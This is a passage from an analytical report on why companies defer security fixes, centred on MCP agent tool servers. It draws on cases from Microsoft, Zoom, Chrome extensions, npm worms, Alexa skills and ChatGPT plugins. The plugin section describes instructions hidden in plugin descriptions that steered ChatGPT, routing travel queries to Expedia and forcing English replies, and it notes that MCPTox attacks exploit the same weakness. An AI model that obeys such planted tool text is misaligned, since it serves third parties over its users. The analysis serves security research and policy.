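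The mailbox permission could be easy or hard to fix late. If Google and Microsoft stopped issuing tokens for whole mailboxes, email servers would have to adapt, much as programs that use OAuth have had to. But if thousands of server developers have to act first, the change will be more like DNSSEC. Checking who is calling a server is easier to add late, because each operator can protect its own server without waiting for others. Rules for how several servers should share a user's authority need agreement from every side, so they are the most likely to become harder to introduce with each new server.

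## Whether companies make the fix later

Google and Microsoft could force email servers to adopt the narrower mailbox permission, but thousands of developers would complain, and most users would never notice the benefit. The chance that somebody makes a postponed fix (q in the two-period model) depends on who gains from doing the work as well as how hard it is.

### Why insecurity can pay

The Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that "perverse incentives" cause at least as much insecurity as technical difficulty does. One of his examples was cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics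 of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

Anderson's explanation for insecure software starts with network effects. A product such as an operating system becomes more valuable as more people use it, and customers who have invested in it find it expensive to leave. Such markets tend to produce one dominant company, so arriving early matters a great deal. Anderson therefore considered it perfectly rational for a company to think "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3." The company also has to attract developers, and compulsory security makes their work harder.

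Anderson was writing about Windows, but MCP's designers made a similar choice when they kept servers easy to build and left most of the security burden to hosts. Host makers compete to support the most tools. A registry needs plenty of listings before anyone will search it, and every check slows a listing down. The first good travel server may keep its users after a safer one appears. MCP's maintainers don't sell the protocol, but developers could have chosen a less demanding one.

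Buyers also can't see how secure a product is. Anderson borrowed George Akerlof's example of a used-car market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Only the sellers know which is which. Buyers start by offering the average, $2,000, but nobody sells a good car at that price, so the price falls to $1,000 and only bad cars are sold. Many tool servers are free, so their authors compete for attention instead of money, but the effect is similar. A registry entry doesn't show whether an author spent a week on access checks. Buyers can't infer much from MCP support either, because authorization is optional. Hosts are somewhat easier to judge, since some model developers publish attack success rates.

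Independent testing could help buyers, depending on who pays for it. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, the vendor chose and paid the evaluator. Anderson found that this encouraged vendors to shop around for the most lenient evaluator. A marketplace that let tool authors buy a security badge from the tester of their choice would have the same problem.

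Finally, the party that could prevent a loss often doesn't suffer it. Anderson cited the economist Hal Varian, who observed that people who would pay $100 to protect their own computers would hardly pay $1 to stop attackers using those computers against Amazon. Similarly, a developer who writes a tool server for email loses little when a stranger steals a user's mail. Registries and protocol maintainers may lose some reputation. The host maker has more at stake because its name is on the assistant and businesses pay for the assistant. Host makers are therefore the most likely to return to safety work they have put off, and hobbyists who write tool servers are the least likely.

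A company's share of the harm also affects whether its promise to act later is believable. In the worked protocol case, the fix costs 1 now or 2.73 later in today's terms. If nobody ever makes it, the harm is 5, plus 0.2 while people wait. Suppose the problem is certain to persist and today's design fits it. A company that bears 30 percent of the harm would lose 1.56 if the fix were never made, so paying 1 today is worthwhile. But after waiting, it would have to pay 2.73 to avoid a loss of 1.5, so it won't. Any company that bears between about 20 and 55 percent of the harm faces the same incentives, and may sincerely intend to make the fix later but then have good financial reasons not to.

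### Kin Lane's charge

Kin Lane, who writes the blog API Evangelist, thinks incentives like these explain why MCP launched without authentication. Lane says the aim was to reach a company's databases and files as quickly as possible, bypassing the access controls on its existing software interfaces. In Lane's view, AI was supposed to make sense of the data, and customers would have to deal with the consequences if it didn't. Lane also blames a division of labour in which engineers ignore business motives, business people ignore technical consequences, and both use that division to avoid responsibility.

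Lane, a critic, infers the designers' motives mainly from who stood to benefit, and cites no document or statement from Anthropic. The designers' stated reason was that the first servers ran locally with access the user already had.

Later events count against the stronger version of the charge. The maintainers had already added an authorization scheme when Lane wrote in April 2025, and they have tightened it several times since. A team that wanted unrestricted access would have had little reason to do either. But authorization is still optional, which leaves much of the burden on whoever deploys a server. Anderson's argument would predict that outcome even if everyone had good intentions.

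### Microsoft stops work on Windows

In the early 2000s, Microsoft returned to security work it had put off. By then Windows dominated personal computing, and its developers had long favoured new features, many of them switched on by default. In 2001 the Code Red worm, a program that spreads by itself, infected more than 300,000 computers in two weeks.

On January 15, 2002, Bill Gates told all Microsoft employees that "Trustworthy Computing" was now the company's highest priority. When they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, they were to choose security. Gates made a commercial argument in the memo, which The Register printed in full in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002). Microsoft was betting on .NET, its plan to connect programs through online services, and he warned that "all those great features won't matter unless customers trust our software."

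Microsoft has given different accounts of what prompted the memo. At the time, its spokesman denied that any particular attack was responsible, according to CRN's *Gates Calls For New Focus On Security* (2002). Ten years later, Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) attributed the memo to the Code Red, Nimda, and "I Love You" outbreaks. Thurrott's *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security* (2002) traced the initiative to an executive's reaction to an embarrassing late-2001 flaw in Windows' support for UPnP, the home-network protocol.

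Microsoft then stopped developing Windows so that its engineers could search the existing code for flaws. Fisher (2002), in *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security*, reported that 8,500 engineers took part, that the work took nearly two months instead of the planned one, and that the wider security effort cost more than $100 million in six months. Microsoft later said that more than 11,000 engineers took part and that the halt lasted ten weeks. *When It Comes to Protection from Vulnerabilities, Process Trumps "Many Eyes"* gives another company figure of more than $200 million for training Windows staff and reviewing Windows Server 2003. By comparison, $200 million was less than a seventh of the $1.5 billion profit that Fisher reported for a single quarter of 2002.

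Microsoft turned this one-off search into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes how it works. An adviser from a central security team joins each project at the planning stage. During design, developers list what an attacker might want and how the attacker could reach it, an exercise called threat modeling. They then use automated tools to search the code for flaws, and feed the program malformed input to see whether it fails. The central team does its own review before release. Microsoft made the process mandatory for software that connects to the internet, handles personal data or is meant for organizations. Lipner and Howard acknowledge that the work squeezed into a few weeks during the 2002 halt should have been spread throughout development.

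The early results were good. Microsoft counted 9 bulletins for flaws rated critical or important in Windows Server 2003's first 320 days on sale, compared with 40 for Windows 2000 Server. Critics suspected that a change in the rating scale had made the newer product look better. Microsoft replied in *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) that it had re-rated the older bulletins by the new rules. However, the counts were Microsoft's own, and one bulletin can cover several flaws. Lipner and Howard themselves called it premature to draw firm conclusions.

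The new process mainly protected people who bought new software. MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003) pointed out that the vast majority of Windows systems in use predated the process, and predicted that it would take several years for even half of servers to run newer versions. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected tens of thousands of machines running Microsoft's database software within minutes, although Microsoft had released a patch months earlier.

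Deferring security work was probably profitable for Microsoft. It won its market first and then bought better security for a small part of its profits, while customers bore most of the damage from the worms. Nobody can know whether a more secure Windows would have lost to a rival in the 1990s. Delay did cost the company something. *What security push?*, a blog post from Purdue University's security center CERIAS, repeats from memory a Microsoft employee's estimate that responding to a major flaw often cost close to $1 million, a figure the writer could not confirm. If the estimate was right, 31 fewer serious bulletins would have saved about $31 million in under a year, nearly a third of the $100 million.

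### Microsoft's relapse

In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to China read email at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce departments. They used a stolen Microsoft signing key, a secret number that proves a login token is genuine. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major security failures, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the attack "was preventable and should never have occurred."

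The stolen key was an example of deferred work. Microsoft had created it in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced such keys by hand, but the company stopped in 2021 after a large cloud outage, before it had finished building an automatic replacement system. The old key therefore still worked in 2023. A separate flaw let the key, which was meant for consumer accounts, open business and government mailboxes too. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. When the board reported, Microsoft still didn't know how they had obtained the key.

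The fix was feasible, and other cloud companies had already paid to do equivalent work. After hackers attacked Google and more than two dozen other companies in 2009, Google rebuilt its login system and automated key replacement wherever it could. Microsoft's customers could hardly have known that its competitors had done this work and Microsoft had not. Even the logs that the State Department used to spot the intrusion were available only to customers who bought a premium license.

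The Cyber Safety Review Board quoted Gates's 2002 memo and found that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos." It recommended that the company consider putting off new features until it had made substantial security improvements. Microsoft had announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, after the intrusion but before the board reported.

According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), the company had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on its Secure Future Initiative for 11 months by April 2025. That is about 31,000 years of work, compared with between 1,400 and 2,100 for the 2002 halt. Microsoft had grown enormously since then and was now also securing a global cloud service, so the increase is not due to delay alone. *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* disputes the company's claim that this was the largest such effort in history, because Microsoft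 had not stopped developing its main products this time, but accepts that the company is sincere about improving.

The work was still going on in July 2026, when Microsoft wrote in a progress report that attackers were using advanced AI models to find and combine flaws faster, while its own staff used AI to detect and repair them. A company can evidently make a deferred fix and later start deferring again. In the two-period model, the company only has to make the fix once, but in practice q has to stay high for as long as people use the product.

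### Zoom's ninety days

Zoom had far less time between becoming successful and having to fix its product. The video-meeting company had designed the product mainly for large organizations with their own IT staff. Its daily meeting participants rose from at most 10 million in December 2019 to more than 200 million in March 2020, as the pandemic closed offices and schools. Strangers began breaking into meetings to shout abuse or show pornography, which people called Zoombombing. On April 1, its chief executive, Eric Yuan, apologized in an open letter to users and said the company had not foreseen such varied use.

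Some of the problems predated the pandemic by years. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that since at least 2016 Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption, which lets only the people in a meeting decrypt it, while keeping keys that could unlock the meetings. It also alleged that a 2018 update had secretly installed a small web server on Mac computers. This let Zoom bypass a warning in Apple's Safari browser that asked users whether they wanted to open the app. The warning added one click, which threatened Zoom's main attraction, its ease of use. When users deleted Zoom, the server remained and could reinstall it.

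The chief pressure on Zoom was publicity. Journalists and researchers exposed flaws, members of Congress asked the FTC to investigate, and several companies, including SpaceX, banned the product, as UC Today (2020) reported. Zoom promised to stop work for 90 days on all features unrelated to privacy, safety or security. In July, Zoom (2020) reported that it had released more than 100 features in that time, hired outside firms to test the platform and set up a council of 36 security chiefs from other organizations. It also made meeting passwords the default for schools and for users of its free service. Because Zoom controlled both the service and the app, it could make changes in weeks that might take years in a shared protocol.

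Zoom did not disclose how much the freeze cost. In November 2020, it agreed to an FTC settlement that required a full security program and independent assessments for 20 years, but no payment, according to Kelley Drye's *Zoom Agrees to Settle FTC's Data Security Charges*. It later agreed to pay $85 million to settle a class action over Zoombombing, data sharing and its encryption claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$85-million payment OKd in 'Zoombombing' case* (2022).

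Those sums were small beside the company's growth. Zoom (2021) reported revenue of $2.65 billion for the financial year that covered most of 2020, up 326 percent, so the class settlement came to about 3 percent of one year's revenue. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2020) argued that deception had helped create this windfall, and that Zoom could have taken the time to bring its security up to standard but saw an opportunity for massive growth. Most of the growth came from the pandemic, so Zoom might have had much of it anyway. Still, deferral did not ruin the company, and the penalties came too late to affect its decision to defer.

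Some of the harm also could not be undone. When the FTC finalized the settlement, Chopra dissented a second time (2021) and cited a criminal case in which the Justice Department accused a Zoom employee in China of passing information about users to the Chinese government. Prosecutors said the information helped officials intimidate relatives of people suspected of joining discussions of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Chopra doubted that the settlement's requirements would have caught this.

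The privacy scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, quoted in MLex's *Dissents over Zoom settlement may offer roadmap to policy shifts*, argue more generally that the FTC often doesn't intervene until a company is large and prominent, so young companies know they can neglect security until then. Most tool authors never become prominent, so they may never face that intervention.

### What could force the fix for agent tools

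Large customers can act sooner than regulators. A bank can refuse to buy an assistant unless every tool server checks its callers, and a host maker that wants the bank's business will comply. But customers mainly demand protection for themselves. Most of Zoom's paying customers were small businesses, and Chopra noted that these often have no security staff and must rely on a seller's claims. A person who installs a free travel server has even less bargaining power.

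Insurance could pass some of this pressure on to smaller companies. An insurer can charge more, or refuse cover, if a company lets its agents install any server they find. Anderson noted that insurers already run laboratories to test equipment for their members. Such a laboratory has good reason to be strict, because the insurers who fund it also pay when the equipment fails. But insurers need a record of claims to price a risk well, and agents are new. A policy also covers mainly what the policyholder could lose, so it gives a tool author little reason to protect strangers unless they can sue.

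Legal liability changes the incentive directly, as the cash-machine example showed. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and can hold its maker liable for a defect caused by missing security updates. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of personal files, but not a privacy violation alone. Someone whose assistant deleted family photographs might have a claim, while someone whose assistant leaked a mailbox would need to rely on data-protection law. Liability also has little effect when the tool's author is anonymous or has no money.

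The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also adopted in 2024, applies even if no victim sues. It covers software and connected devices that companies supply commercially in the EU, and its deadlines are staggered.

| Date | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| September 11, 2026 | Makers must report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents. An early warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. |
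| December 11, 2027 | Products must meet security rules on design and default settings, and makers must handle flaws and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. |

As of December 2026, makers have to report attacks, but the design rules don't take effect for another year. Those rules include controls against unauthorized access and a duty to process only the data a product needs for its purpose. The second duty is similar to the argument for the narrower mailbox permission. The highest fines are €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, so a large host maker could itself lose money over failures whose losses would otherwise fall on other people.

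The Act applies unevenly across an AI tool ecosystem. It clearly covers a desktop host application that a company sells in the EU and a paid email server that runs on the user's machine. A hobbyist's free server generally falls outside the Act. A travel server that runs only on its operator's computers probably does too, unless a covered product needs it to work and that product's maker is responsible for it. Merely hosting packages in an open repository doesn't count as supplying them. A foundation that supports open-source software for commercial use has lighter duties and faces no fines.

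The Act requires host makers to check the third-party components they build into their products. A server that the user adds later is probably not such a component, so the Act may leave the user to check it, even though these servers are where an agent platform is most exposed.

The deadline also gives companies an incentive to release products before it. Products on the market before December 11, 2027 have to meet the design rules only if their makers substantially modify them afterwards, although the reporting duty covers older products too. A company could therefore release an email server with access to the whole mailbox before that date and leave the copies sold by then unchanged.

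## The record of earlier add-on markets and AI products

Microsoft and Zoom repaired software they had written themselves, but much of the software that needs fixing on an agent platform belongs to outside developers. Operators of platforms for browser extensions, code packages, voice apps and chatbot plugins faced this problem earlier, and they differed in what they built at the start and what they left until later.

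### Chrome extensions

A browser extension is a small program, usually made by an outside developer, that adds a feature such as ad blocking. Many extensions can read and change the web pages a person visits, so a bad one can do about as much damage as a bad email server. Firefox extensions already had well-known flaws when Google opened Chrome to extensions in 2009, and Google built in three protections from the start. It divided each extension into a part that interacts with web pages and a more powerful part that does not. It also kept the extension's code separate from the page's code and required developers to declare the permissions an extension needed.

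*An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* (Carlini, Felt and Wagner, 2012) examined how well this had worked by reviewing the 50 most popular extensions and 50 chosen at random. It found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of the 100 extensions. Keeping the two kinds of code apart worked best, since only three extensions had a flaw in the part that handles web pages. Permissions limited the damage from half of the flaws in the more powerful part.

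Precautions that Google left optional were much less effective. In 31 extensions, developers created flaws by ignoring one of two simple practices, one of which was loading code over an encrypted connection. Carlini and colleagues calculated that banning two unsafe ways of loading scripts would have prevented 47 of the 50 most serious flaws, with modest extra work for developers. Google planned to enforce some of the bans they proposed.

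Google had designed the three protections for honest developers who make mistakes, and it relied on scanning the store to catch malicious ones. *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015) reported that Google had detected 9,523 malicious extensions in three years, nearly 10 percent of all submissions. Google removed half of them within 25 minutes of their creation. Fewer than 100, or about 1 percent, escaped immediate detection, but those infected more than 50 million users.

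Scanning never caught up with malware in the Chrome Web Store. Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024) estimated in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* that 280 million users had installed an extension containing malware over about three years. That figure probably counts some people more than once, because it appears to add up the users of each extension.

One weakness was that an extension could download more code after Google had reviewed it. Every extension has a manifest, a file that lists its parts and permissions, and each version of the manifest format has its own rules. Manifest V3, released in late 2020, requires developers to include all the code in the package that Google reviews. It also restricts how extensions intercept web requests, a technique many ad blockers relied on. Google planned to retire Manifest V2 by January 2023 but paused after developers objected. The table combines dates from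 Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline* with the history in Pantelaios and Kapravelos (2024), *Manifest V3 Unveiled*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Late 2020 | Google introduces V3 |
| January 2022 | The store stops accepting new public V2 extensions |
| 2023 | Google pauses the retirement of V2 |
| June 2024 | Test versions of Chrome begin warning V2 users |
| July 2025 | Chrome disables V2 extensions for all ordinary users |
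| August 31, 2026 | Google removes the last V2 extensions from the store |

Pantelaios and Kapravelos found that fewer than 5 percent of extensions had switched to Manifest V3 before the pause. By May 2024, 85 percent of actively maintained extensions had switched, according to Google figures in Android Authority's *Chrome will begin phasing out old extensions with Manifest V3 next week* (2024). But many extensions have no active maintainer. Hsu and colleagues found that 60 percent of the extensions in the store had never been updated, and that half of a group known to be vulnerable in 2021 were still in the store, unfixed, two years later.

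The move also took some ad blockers away from users. The Next Web's *Google is about to disable uBlock Origin* reported that the move would end support for uBlock Origin and other ad blockers that depend on dynamic filtering. Other developers adapted, and AdGuard's technology chief, quoted in Google's *Resuming the transition to Manifest V3*, expected ad blockers like his to stay "up to the task."

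V3 made attacks harder without stopping them. Pantelaios and Kapravelos converted 517 malicious V2 extensions to the new format, and 154 of them, or 30 percent, still worked. After a further change to get around the new rules, 290 worked. The conversion was as likely to break a harmless extension as a malicious one, so some of the initial drop came from broken software rather than better security. Attackers have since made the same kind of change. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) describes malicious extensions that pose as AI tools and work under V3.

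The repair took nearly six years even though Google controlled both the browser and the store. Google could have switched V2 off at any time, but doing so early would have disabled most of the extensions people used. Some of the delay came from the argument over ad blocking, so Google might have finished sooner if it had banned downloaded code separately.

### npm and the Shai-Hulud worm

npm, the public code store where the fake Postmark package appeared, grew by letting almost anyone publish. Developers often automate this with an access token, a secret string that lets their build software release new versions of a package. Until October 2025, a token could last indefinitely. Anyone who stole one could publish under the developer's name.

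GitHub, which runs npm, offered a safer way to publish packages before the worst attacks. Trusted publishing gives the build software a short-lived credential for each release, so there is no permanent token to steal. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) announced it on July 31 as an optional feature.

In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud began spreading through npm. It stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their packages, which then stole credentials from other developers. The first wave compromised about 180 packages. GitHub responded by making new publishing tokens expire after seven days by default and 90 days at most. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) said this followed practices "already adopted across the industry," so the company could have learned of them without an attack.

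GitHub gave developers until December 9 to replace their older tokens. The worm returned about two weeks before that deadline, according to Hackread's *Shai Hulud npm Worm Impacts 26,000+ Repos in Supply Chain Attack* (2025). CyberScoop reported that this time it infected almost 500 packages and exposed more than 26,000 GitHub repositories in less than 24 hours.

Package maintainers did much of the repair work. Socket quoted a maintainer of Electron, a toolkit for building desktop applications, whose team had to move more than 50 packages to trusted publishing, which it had already planned to do. Another developer, Wesley Todd, objected to "the toil of manually minting a token every week" for projects that could not use the new method.

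Attackers then found a way through trusted publishing. On May 11, 2026, a group called TeamPCP took over the release process of TanStack, a popular set of web-development packages. Akamai explained that the attackers did not need to steal a long-lived token because they used TanStack's own build system and npm's token-free publishing route. Unit 42 counted 84 malicious files published across 42 TanStack packages within six minutes. By the end of the day, the worm had produced 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages. Its source code became public the next day, and copycats followed.

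The fixes of 2026 go further. GitHub now freezes important npm accounts for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a recovery code, to give the real owner time to react. Maintainers can also require a person to approve each release. Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, waits three days before proposing a new version, except for security fixes. Version 12 of npm stops packages from running scripts during installation unless the user allows it, which is a breaking change because several popular packages depend on such scripts.

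GitHub also began scanning packages before making them available. ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* reported that four infected packages still got through 111 days after an earlier wave, even though their malicious code was identical to that wave's.

This matches Böhme and Moore's model, in which an attacker moves to the next weakest point after each repair. npm's operators learned from each round, and they probably could not have predicted the TanStack attack in detail. But each round did a lot of damage, because the worm turned one compromise into hundreds within a day. GitHub could also have introduced expiring tokens and a three-day delay, both ordinary precautions, years earlier, when fewer packages would have had to change.

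### Alexa skills

Amazon opened its voice assistant, Alexa, to outside developers in 2015. Their voice apps are called skills, but they are unrelated to the instruction bundles of the same name that AI agents load. A skill's code runs on a server its developer controls. Amazon tests how the skill responds before listing it, but its reviewers don't see the code, and the developer can change it later without another review.

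To test the review, Cheng, Wilson and colleagues spent 15 months submitting apps that deliberately broke the platforms' rules on content and privacy (*Dangerous Skills Got Certified*). Amazon certified all 234 of their Alexa skills, 193 on the first attempt and 41 after resubmission (VPA Sec Lab, *Experiment Results*). Google, whose voice assistant had a similar design, certified 148 of 381. Its reviewers also did not see the apps' code, yet they rejected 61 percent, so Amazon could have done considerably better without changing its architecture.

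The experiment measured the quality of the review, not harm to users. The researchers removed the forbidden content once a skill had passed and added spoken warnings to some of the riskiest skills. They also tested 755 existing Alexa skills for children and found that 31, about 4 percent, broke the rules.

*Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, a 2021 study of 90,194 Alexa skills by Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues, showed how a developer could exploit Amazon's review. The researchers published skills under the names of well-known companies, including Microsoft and Samsung. They also published a trip planner and changed its code after Amazon had approved it, so that it asked users for their phone numbers. But they found no substantial abuse when they looked for developers who imitated other skills' names to capture those skills' users.

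That finding supports deferral more strongly than anything in the history of Chrome or npm does. Amazon's review was weak for years, but researchers who looked for one well-known kind of attack found little of it. *Researchers Snuck 234 Policy-Flouting Alexa Skills Past Amazon*, a trade-press report, said in its headline that users "probably needn't worry."

Part of the explanation may be that Amazon had restricted the data a skill could receive. Skills receive a structured request rather than a recording of the user's voice, and each skill gets a different identifier for the same person. Those early choices limited some of the damage that poor vetting might have allowed. An assistant with access to a mailbox could expose much more. Some abuse may also have gone unnoticed, because outsiders can't inspect the code that skills run.

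Amazon told Cheng and colleagues that it had added certification checks, and Ruhr-Universität Bochum reported that the company was working on countermeasures to some of the problems in the later study. Neither response dealt with the underlying difficulty. *When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On* (2022) argues that the platforms' architecture had made certification a "seemingly intractable problem." To review the code, Amazon would have had to persuade developers to hand it over and submit every change. *SkillScanner* (2023) reported that there were more than 100,000 skills and still described policy violations as prevalent.

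### ChatGPT plugins

OpenAI made a similar choice in March 2023, when it introduced plugins that let ChatGPT call outside services. Developers ran the plugins on their own servers. In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) examined 268 plugins that summer. They listed ways that plugins, users and the platform could attack one another, read each plugin's description and technical specification, and then tried the suspicious ones in ChatGPT. The table shows how many plugins had the potential for some of these attacks.

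| Potential attack | Plugins |
|---|---|
| Manipulate users | 37 |
| Collect users' data | 35 |
| Take over a user's account with another service | 27 |
| Capture all requests on a topic | 14 |
| Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
| Take control of the ChatGPT session | 6 |
| Take over a user's computer | 2 |

These counts measure risky features, not attacks, and some may have been honest mistakes or necessary for the plugin's job. One plugin for managing remote computers prompted users for their passwords or private keys. Expedia's plugin included an instruction for ChatGPT to use it for any travel question. When the researchers installed two rival travel plugins alongside it, ChatGPT sent travel requests to Expedia without asking which plugin they preferred.

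A plugin called AMZPRO, which helps people write product descriptions, included an instruction for ChatGPT always to reply in English. ChatGPT followed it for the whole session, even when the user wrote in another language and never used the plugin. This instruction was harmless, but a malicious developer could have given harmful ones the same way. Iqbal and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, which replied that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers advised designers of such platforms to consider security early, so that later fixes would not require changing the basic architecture.

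OpenAI closed the plugin system in 2024. This was fairly easy because the system was about a year old and OpenAI controlled the only application that used it. But developers could rebuild their plugins as Actions inside GPTs, which are customized versions of ChatGPT, and Iqbal and colleagues note that Actions have a similar structure to plugins.

MCP launched 16 months after the AMZPRO test and had the same weakness, which the attacks in MCPTox exploit. The argument for waiting depends on builders using what they learn in the meantime, and in this case the lesson was public well before MCP launched.

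### Products under one operator's control

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a clear example of a mistake that was easy to reverse. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016, and users soon got it to post racist and abusive messages. The company took it offline within a day, and later said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. The messages offended people and embarrassed Microsoft, but the company could withdraw Tay without breaking anyone else's software because no outside developer had built anything that relied on it.

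Driverless taxis are also under one operator's control, but a failure can injure someone before the operator reacts. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers from 2021 to 2024. The comparison covered about 50 million driverless miles and counted only crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police.

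Waymo's staff reached similar conclusions in the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. The largest difference was at intersections, where the cars had 96 percent fewer crashes with reported injuries, according to ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections*. Waymo's figures to March 2026, published by EVwire, cover more than 220 million miles and show 82 percent fewer crashes that caused injuries.

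General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, lost its business after one crash. In October 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a Cruise car then ran over her and dragged her 20 feet. California suspended the company's license to run driverless cars. Regulators accused Cruise of withholding information, and almost its entire executive team left, Fortune (2024) reported. Cruise later admitted filing a false report to influence federal investigators and accepted a $500,000 fine, according to Traffic Technology Today's *GM pulls the plug on Cruise robotaxi project*.

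The fine was a tiny part of the cost. Cruise lost GM another $1.3 billion in 2024 while earning little, and GM stopped funding its robotaxis that December. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Cruise had operating losses of more than $10 billion since 2016 and revenue of less than $500 million. Most of those losses came before the crash, so they can't be attributed to that one safety failure.

These figures don't measure what Waymo or Cruise spent on safety, so they can't establish that Waymo invested in it and Cruise did not. They also don't show that Cruise's cars crashed more often. IIHS counted 50 Cruise crashes that a person would have reported, but could not calculate a rate because Cruise had not disclosed its mileage. Waymo's safety record relative to human drivers also varied widely by city. Its crash rate was 76 percent below theirs in Phoenix but only 35 percent below in San Francisco,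 where Cruise had its accident.

The two companies also had different owners and managers. GM had been funding Cruise's heavy losses and might have given up on it anyway. Cruise's handling of the investigation probably did as much damage as the crash. The case is better evidence about incentives, because a state regulator could take away Cruise's license, which gave the company a strong reason to prevent harm or at least report it honestly. Tool server developers don't need a license, so they lack that incentive.

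### Control and dependence

Two factors help explain why some of these repairs were quicker than others: whether a single party could withdraw the product, and whether outsiders already depended on it, for example because they had built software that needed it. The table leaves out Waymo, which kept operating.

| Case | Could one party withdraw it? | Did outsiders depend on it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
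| Tay | Yes | No | Offline within a day |
| Cruise | Yes, and regulators could stop it | Riders did, but few developers | License suspended soon after the crash; funding ended 14 months later |
| ChatGPT plugins | Yes | Somewhat, after about a year | Closed in 2024, but a similar design continued |
| Alexa skills | Yes | Yes | More checks, but code still outside the review |
| Chrome extensions | Yes | Yes | Nearly six years to retire V2 |
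| npm packages | From the store, but not from users' machines | Yes, heavily | Repairs still under way in 2026 |

Different parts of an AI tool ecosystem resemble different products in the table. A company's own host application is closest to Tay, unless outside tools rely on the part that needs changing. A marketplace is more like Chrome's store. MCP is harder to fix after release than any product in the table, because nobody can withdraw the copies already in use.

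Six cases can't show how often deferral goes wrong. Most are well documented because something failed or researchers expected it to, while a market that deferred safety work without harm would attract little attention. The two properties are also hard to separate from age and size, since the slowest repairs were in the oldest markets. But a few cases can still count against a general rule. Chrome is evidence against the idea that central control makes a late repair easy, and Alexa against the idea that weak vetting soon leads to widespread, visible abuse.

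## What followed when agent platforms put security off

MCP now has a two-year record. Its designers left authorization out of the first version, when servers ran on the user's machine, and added it in stages as use of the protocol grew. That makes MCP the most direct test of deferring security so far, although nobody can rerun it with a stricter first version for comparison.

### Authorization in five revisions

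*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the first four revisions of MCP. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the fifth.

| Revision | Change to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No requirements for remote servers |
| March 2025 | Remote servers that use authorization must follow OAuth 2.1, and client programs should be able to register themselves automatically |
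| June 2025 | A server must check that an access token names it as the recipient, so that a token for one server can't open another |
| November 2025 | Clients should preferably identify themselves with a published description instead of registering automatically |
| July 2026 | Clients must check which authorization server sent a login response, and automatic registration begins its retirement |

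The requirements apply only to servers that use authorization. In May 2026 the NSA guidance still quoted a statement in MCP's documentation that authorization was optional, and the changes announced in July don't make it compulsory. Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026) calls a remote server that requires no credentials from its callers "a conformant implementation."

The NSA analysts also found that MCP did not specify how to renew or revoke an access token and left audit logs to each implementer. They told organizations to compensate by sandboxing tools, signing messages, filtering what tools return and scanning their own networks for unauthorized servers. No protocol could do the sandboxing for them, but a shared specification could include message signing, and when it doesn't, every organization has to arrange it separately.

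Automatic registration illustrates why MCP's designers feared acting early. It lets a client program register with an authorization server it has not used before, which suits a protocol that connects any client to any server. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that offered it and found 325 security flaws, with at least one in every server. Registration itself was flawed in 96.6 percent of them. The maintainers deprecated the method 16 months after recommending it. If they had made the March 2025 scheme compulsory, every remote server would have depended on a method they later deprecated.

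But in those 16 months, the alternative was often no protection at all. Zhou and colleagues found 3,233 servers that let anyone use their tools. Even a flawed login stops callers who don't know how to exploit the flaw. A compulsory check could also have accepted a simple secret key instead of requiring OAuth, and 2,312 of the servers they found were already using one.

### A large redesign after twenty months

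Use of MCP also grew over the same period. Monthly downloads of its main software development kits were close to half a billion by July 2026, according to Model Context Protocol. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported a fourfold increase during the year. Downloads exaggerate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but other measures rose too. In August, tool calls through OpenAI reached 98 times their January level, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).

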